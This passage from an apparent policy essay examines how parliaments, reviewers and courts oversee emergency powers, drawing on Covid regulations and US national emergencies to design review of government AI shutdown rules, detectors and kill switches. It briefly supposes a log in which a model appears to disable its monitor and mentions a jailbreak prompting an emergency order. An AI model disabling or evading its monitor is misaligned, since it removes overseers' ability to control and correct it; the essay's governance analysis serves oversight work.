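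The security minister, Angela Eagle, said in the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) that she did not think anyone had ever used the emergency powers in their present form, and the official responsible for the Act agreed.

Covid was the obvious occasion to use those powers, but the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021) explains that ministers instead imposed England's lockdowns under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Under that Act's urgent procedure, a minister can make regulations first and seek Parliament's approval later, simply by declaring the matter urgent. The minister also chooses how long the regulations last, and Parliament cannot amend them.

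Ministers gave two related reasons for avoiding the 2004 Act. Michael Gove said it was meant for a "bolt from the blue", whereas the pandemic had developed gradually. Lord Bethell, a health minister, said that because the government had known the virus was coming, someone would probably have challenged the regulations in court and won. Ruth Fox, the director of the Hansard Society, found this argument unconvincing. Even so, ministers generally cannot use the Act if existing legislation would do the job without serious delay.

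Monthly renewal would also have been a burden. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness called it untenable for some of the powers that Scotland and Northern Ireland needed. A Commons committee thought ministers could at least have used the 2004 Act as a "stop-gap" while MPs examined a permanent law properly. That seems right, since the heaviest burden would have come only if the stop-gap had lasted for months.

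Under the 2004 Act, ministers may have to use an older law if it covers the emergency, even if its safeguards are weaker. Similarly, if the direction powers in the cyber security bill were enough to shut down an AI system, ministers could say that the 2004 Act, with its seven-day vote, was not available to them.

### What Parliament lost during Covid

By the end of the 2019–21 session, ministers had laid 425 sets of Covid-related regulations before Parliament. Of these, 398 had become law by then, and only 25 needed Parliament's approval first, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee.

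Some of the haste was unnecessary. On 11 May 2020 the government advised people to wear face coverings. Ministers then had almost five weeks to prepare regulations making them compulsory on public transport from 15 June, but they used the urgent procedure, and Parliament received the regulations that day. In September, the "rule of six" made it a crime to meet in larger groups. Ministers published it half an hour before it took effect.

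Later votes were a poor substitute for votes beforehand. When Parliament debated the third set of amendments to the lockdown rules, the fourth was already in force. Tom Hickman, a law professor, told the committee that nobody seemed to know what would have happened if either House had rejected one of these amendments. Members were therefore unlikely to reject any, whatever they thought of them.

Scrutiny beforehand achieved more, even when rushed. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020, which gave ministers other emergency powers, in three sitting days, but MPs still secured an amendment requiring councils to take account of a dead person's religious beliefs when disposing of the body. Afterwards, MPs voted every six months on whether to keep the Act, but had to accept or reject it whole. Scottish Legal News' *Parliament not given enough of a say on Covid laws, conclude MPs* reports that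 a Commons committee criticised these "take it or leave it" votes.

The Coronavirus Act also shows how emergency planning can stay inside government. After Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 simulation of a flu outbreak, officials drafted legislation that they later used in writing the Act. They did not consult Parliament on the draft. MPs could probably have examined it before the pandemic, so the three-day rush was partly avoidable.

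The official Covid Inquiry has since recommended that Parliament normally approve far-reaching public-health regulations before they take effect. It said urgent regulations that skip this step should typically expire within two months. The UK Government replied in March 2026 that future ministers would have to choose the procedure case by case, but it agreed to review the 2004 Act, with a report due by March 2027.

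### America's six-monthly review

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 relies more on a duty to review. A president who declares a national emergency can use special powers granted by many other statutes. Every six months, each House of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on whether to end the emergency.

Congress treats the reviews required by the National Emergencies Act as optional and has mostly not held them. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) found that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reviewed the emergency over Iran twice in 1980. Its chairman, Frank Church, had led the committee that drafted much of the Act. After that, the report found no public record of Congress or its committees discussing whether to end an emergency until 2005–06. Up to February 2025, members had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and one had become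 law.

The Washington Times (2023) counted 41 US national emergencies still in force in June 2023, the oldest dating from 1979. Presidents have declared more since. CounselStack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies* records that the emergency declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 was still in force 23 years later, when the president renewed it again.

Each of these emergencies ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. An expiry date does little to restrain officials who can renew their own powers. congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) reproduces a message to Congress that extended the April 2025 emergency behind President Trump's global tariffs. The Supreme Court had struck down those tariffs a month earlier.

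*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) explains that majorities in both Houses of Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled such arrangements unconstitutional in 1983. The president can now veto a resolution to end an emergency, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each House to override the veto.

According to The Lobby News' *H.J.Res. 72*, the House voted 219 to 211 on 11 February 2026 for a resolution to end one of the tariff emergencies, but overriding a veto with the same number voting would have taken 287 votes. The vote came eleven months after the resolution was introduced in March 2025, although the Act gives a committee 15 days to report and the House three more to vote. The National Taxpayers Union, in *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules*, accuses the House of getting around these deadlines.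 In June 2026 Representative Chip Roy introduced the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would require Congress to approve national emergencies.

The American record is good evidence that legislators neglect a review when skipping it has no consequences. It does not prove that strict expiry works, because British ministers avoided using the one law that had it. A legislature that wants a strict AI shutdown law to be used would have to close off the looser alternatives, such as the export-control powers that the AI Kill Switch Act would leave in place.

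Expiry has the same weakness as Ackerman's rising majorities. Under both the British and the American Acts, actions taken before a power lapsed remain valid, so expiry would not reverse the deletion of a model.

### Reviewers who can see secret evidence

Legislators voting on whether to renew a power may not know how officials have used it, because much of the evidence is secret. Britain has three kinds of reviewer who can see at least some of that evidence.

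| Reviewer | What they see | When | What they can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation | Public and secret material on how officials use terrorism laws | Usually after use, in regular reports | Nothing directly, but can recommend changes |
| Judicial commissioners | The application for a surveillance warrant and the minister's reasons | Before use, or within days in urgent cases | Can refuse the warrant |
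| Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament | Secret material, unless ministers withhold it | Mostly after use | Nothing directly, but can report to Parliament |

The Independent Reviewer is a security-cleared lawyer from outside government. Like the evaluators now working inside AI companies, the Reviewer can see a great deal but cannot order changes.

The Reviewer's recommendations can still have a large effect. In 2015 David Anderson, then the Reviewer, recommended that judges approve surveillance warrants, and Parliament adopted a version of this the following year. But an earlier Reviewer, Lord Carlile, spent years criticising how often the police used a power to stop and search people without suspicion. Each authorisation lasted at most 28 days, but as with American emergencies, the people using the power could also renew it, and the police and ministers did so continuously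 for the whole of London from 2001. The government restricted the power only in 2010, after losing at the European Court of Human Rights.

The system that followed Anderson's report is called the double lock. A minister first decides that a warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve that decision. In an urgent case the minister can act alone, but the commissioner must rule within three working days. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends, and the commissioner can order officials to destroy what they collected.

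This would suit AI shutdowns quite well. A minister could suspend a model at once and go before a judge within three days, much as California allows for mobile networks. A judge should have to approve any deletion in advance. The double lock has weaknesses, though. The judge normally hears only the government's side, and applies the principles of judicial review instead of deciding the matter afresh. Commissioners refuse few warrants, which could mean that officials prepare their applications carefully or that the judges rarely challenge them.

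The Intelligence and Security Committee depends more on ministers' cooperation, as its incomplete examination of the strike on Reyaad Khan showed. The prime minister must also clear its reports before publication. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Downing Street in October 2019, but the public could not read it until July 2020, after an election.

Being briefed on a secret programme has not always enabled members of Congress to judge it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller attended a White House briefing on a secret programme of surveillance without warrants. He wrote to the vice-president that he could not properly evaluate it, because he was not a technician or a lawyer and was not allowed to consult anyone who was. Politicians reviewing a secret trigger for intervening against an AI system would be in the same position unless they could bring technical staff with them.

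A committee of this kind could also review a rule before it takes effect. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 26* (2004) records that, during debate on what became the Civil Contingencies Act, the Conservative MP Patrick Mercer proposed sending emergency regulations first to a committee of Privy Counsellors (senior politicians who can receive confidential briefings), chosen to reflect the balance of parties in the Commons. The Act contains no such committee. One would be a sensible way to examine the parts of a shutdown rule that have to stay secret, such as a detector's settings, while the rest of Parliament debated the published conditions.

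### Going to court afterwards

A company that has lost its model, or a hospital that has lost the use of one, may ask a court to review the order. The British Supreme Court judge Lord Sales writes in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024) that the court would examine whether the official had the legal power to act, followed a fair procedure and reached a reasonable decision.

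Judges in these cases rarely hear witnesses or order the government to hand over documents. They rely on the government's duty of candour, which requires it to explain the relevant facts fully even when they harm its case. This works well enough when the dispute is about law, but whether a model hid something from its monitor is a question of technical fact. Sales expects courts to need more expert evidence and cross-examination when they review automated systems.

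If the government's evidence is secret, the judge may consider it in a closed hearing, without the company or its lawyers. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, argues on the company's behalf. But after seeing the secret evidence, the advocate normally cannot discuss the case with the company without permission. This would be a serious handicap in an AI case. Suppose the secret evidence is a log in which a model appears to disable its monitor. The company's engineers might recognise the event as a routine software update, but the advocate could not show them the log.

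The British government's order against Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, shows how long court review can take. In October 2009 the Treasury told British financial firms to stop dealing with the bank, which it believed had served companies involved in Iran's nuclear programme. The order lapsed after a year. In June 2013 the Supreme Court quashed it, finding that the Treasury should have let the bank respond beforehand and had singled it out without good reason. The court held part of the hearing in secret but concluded that the secret material made no difference to its decision. The government settled the bank's claim for damages in 2019, nearly ten years after the order.

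Unlike a large bank, a small company that had built its product on a suspended model probably could not survive a wait that long. British law also gives no general right to compensation when the government acts unlawfully, so a claimant has to prove something more, such as negligence or a breach of human rights.

American judges tend to defer to the president on whether an emergency exists, which Diamond notes they often treat as a political question outside their role. They are more willing to decide whether an action exceeded the statute behind it, the ground on which the Supreme Court struck down Trump's tariffs and Biden's cancellation of student debt. In June 2026, a court would therefore have been more likely to examine whether export-control law covered Fable 5 than whether the jailbreak was dangerous. Diamond wants judges to look harder at the facts when a government has a record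 of misusing emergencies.

Requiring more parliamentary approval for a rule can reduce judicial review of it, because British courts can strike down regulations but not an Act of Parliament. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness said that Covid regulations made under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 would have been open to challenge in a way that the Coronavirus Act was not. If Parliament wrote a trigger into a statute, a hospital could still challenge an official who misapplied it, but could not ask a court to strike down the trigger itself.

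Whatever the standard of review, a court can temporarily block a deletion only if it hears of the order in time. A law that allowed deletion could require officials to suspend the model first and wait, say, 14 days before anyone erased the weights. The delay would add little risk if the model was securely offline, but it would be harder to justify if someone was about to steal the weights.

### Reviewing a shutdown that nobody ordered

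An automatic shutdown may leave a court without an obvious decision to review. Sales considers whether an automated system's output counts as a "decision" in law. One answer is to hold the public authority that chose the system responsible for whatever the system does. A hospital affected by the shutdown could then challenge the choice of trigger, even though no official made a decision when the shutdown happened.

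When a statute gives an official discretion, the official must consider each case on its merits and cannot follow a fixed rule blindly. Sales thinks this may rule out fully automated decisions under some existing powers. A British minister who connected a general shutdown power to an automatic trigger might therefore be acting unlawfully even before the trigger fired. Parliament could remove the doubt by expressly authorising automatic shutdowns, which is a practical reason to put them in public law.

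Explaining what happened may also be difficult, because some detectors are so complex that even their designers cannot say why they raised an alarm. Sales suggests that if an authority can't explain its system, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and order a human official to make it again. That would help someone refused a welfare payment, but it would do much less for a hospital whose system had already been off for a week.

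Challenges to government decisions in Britain must normally begin promptly, and within three months at the latest. Sales would extend this deadline for opaque systems, because outsiders may need longer to find out what went wrong.

The hardest question may be whether the alarm was right. A successful shutdown prevents the disaster that would have proved it necessary, so it can look like a false alarm. Investigators could restart a copy of the model on an isolated network, give it the same instructions and see what it does. The test might be inconclusive if the shutdown had wiped the model's working memory, or if the model's behaviour had depended on other systems that had since changed.

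The log of alarms is also misleading if it covers only shutdowns, because it leaves out emergencies that the detector missed and alarms that staff decided not to act on, like the one OpenAI received before the Hugging Face attack.

### What a reviewer of an AI shutdown rule would need

Some of the proposed AI laws require a report to the legislature after a shutdown, but none would give a reviewer everything needed to judge whether the rule was working. A reviewer would need five things that officials and companies have to prepare before any emergency:

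1. A log of every alarm, whether or not it led to a shutdown, with the detector's settings at the time and a later judgement on whether the alarm was false.
2. The results of drills, including how long each shutdown took, whom officials failed to reach, and which hospitals or utilities could not manage without the system.
3. The model's weights, its operating records and, where possible, its working memory at the moment of shutdown. Officials should keep the evidence they relied on as well.
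4. The name of the person who ordered the shutdown. If it was automatic, the log should name whoever approved the trigger and whoever last changed its settings.
5. A date on which the rule lapses unless the legislature renews it.

The log is more informative when it covers many systems. Suppose a statute allows each system an average of one false shutdown in ten years. A single system has about a 10% chance of a false shutdown in its first year even if the detector meets that limit, so one mistake proves very little. Fifty such systems should have about five false shutdowns a year in total. Seven or more would happen by chance in roughly one year in four, but twelve or more in only about one year in 180, so a reviewer who found twelve would have good reason to suspect the detector. This assumes that the mistakes are independent. If one faulty update set off all fifty detectors at once, the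 reviewer would need to look for the fault instead of relying on the count.

Drill results need some protection, because a list of hospitals without a working fallback would be useful to an attacker. The reviewer could see the full list and publish only the number that failed. A public version of the log could include yearly totals but leave out the detector's settings.

The lapse date is the most awkward requirement, because a divided legislature might fail to renew a good rule and leave the government with no power to stop a dangerous system. Legislators could reduce this risk by setting the date well clear of an election and requiring the reviewer to report several months before the rule lapses. They could also keep the company's duty to maintain a working switch in force after the government's power to order its use ends. In an emergency, the legislature would then only have to restore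 that power, because the switch would still be there.
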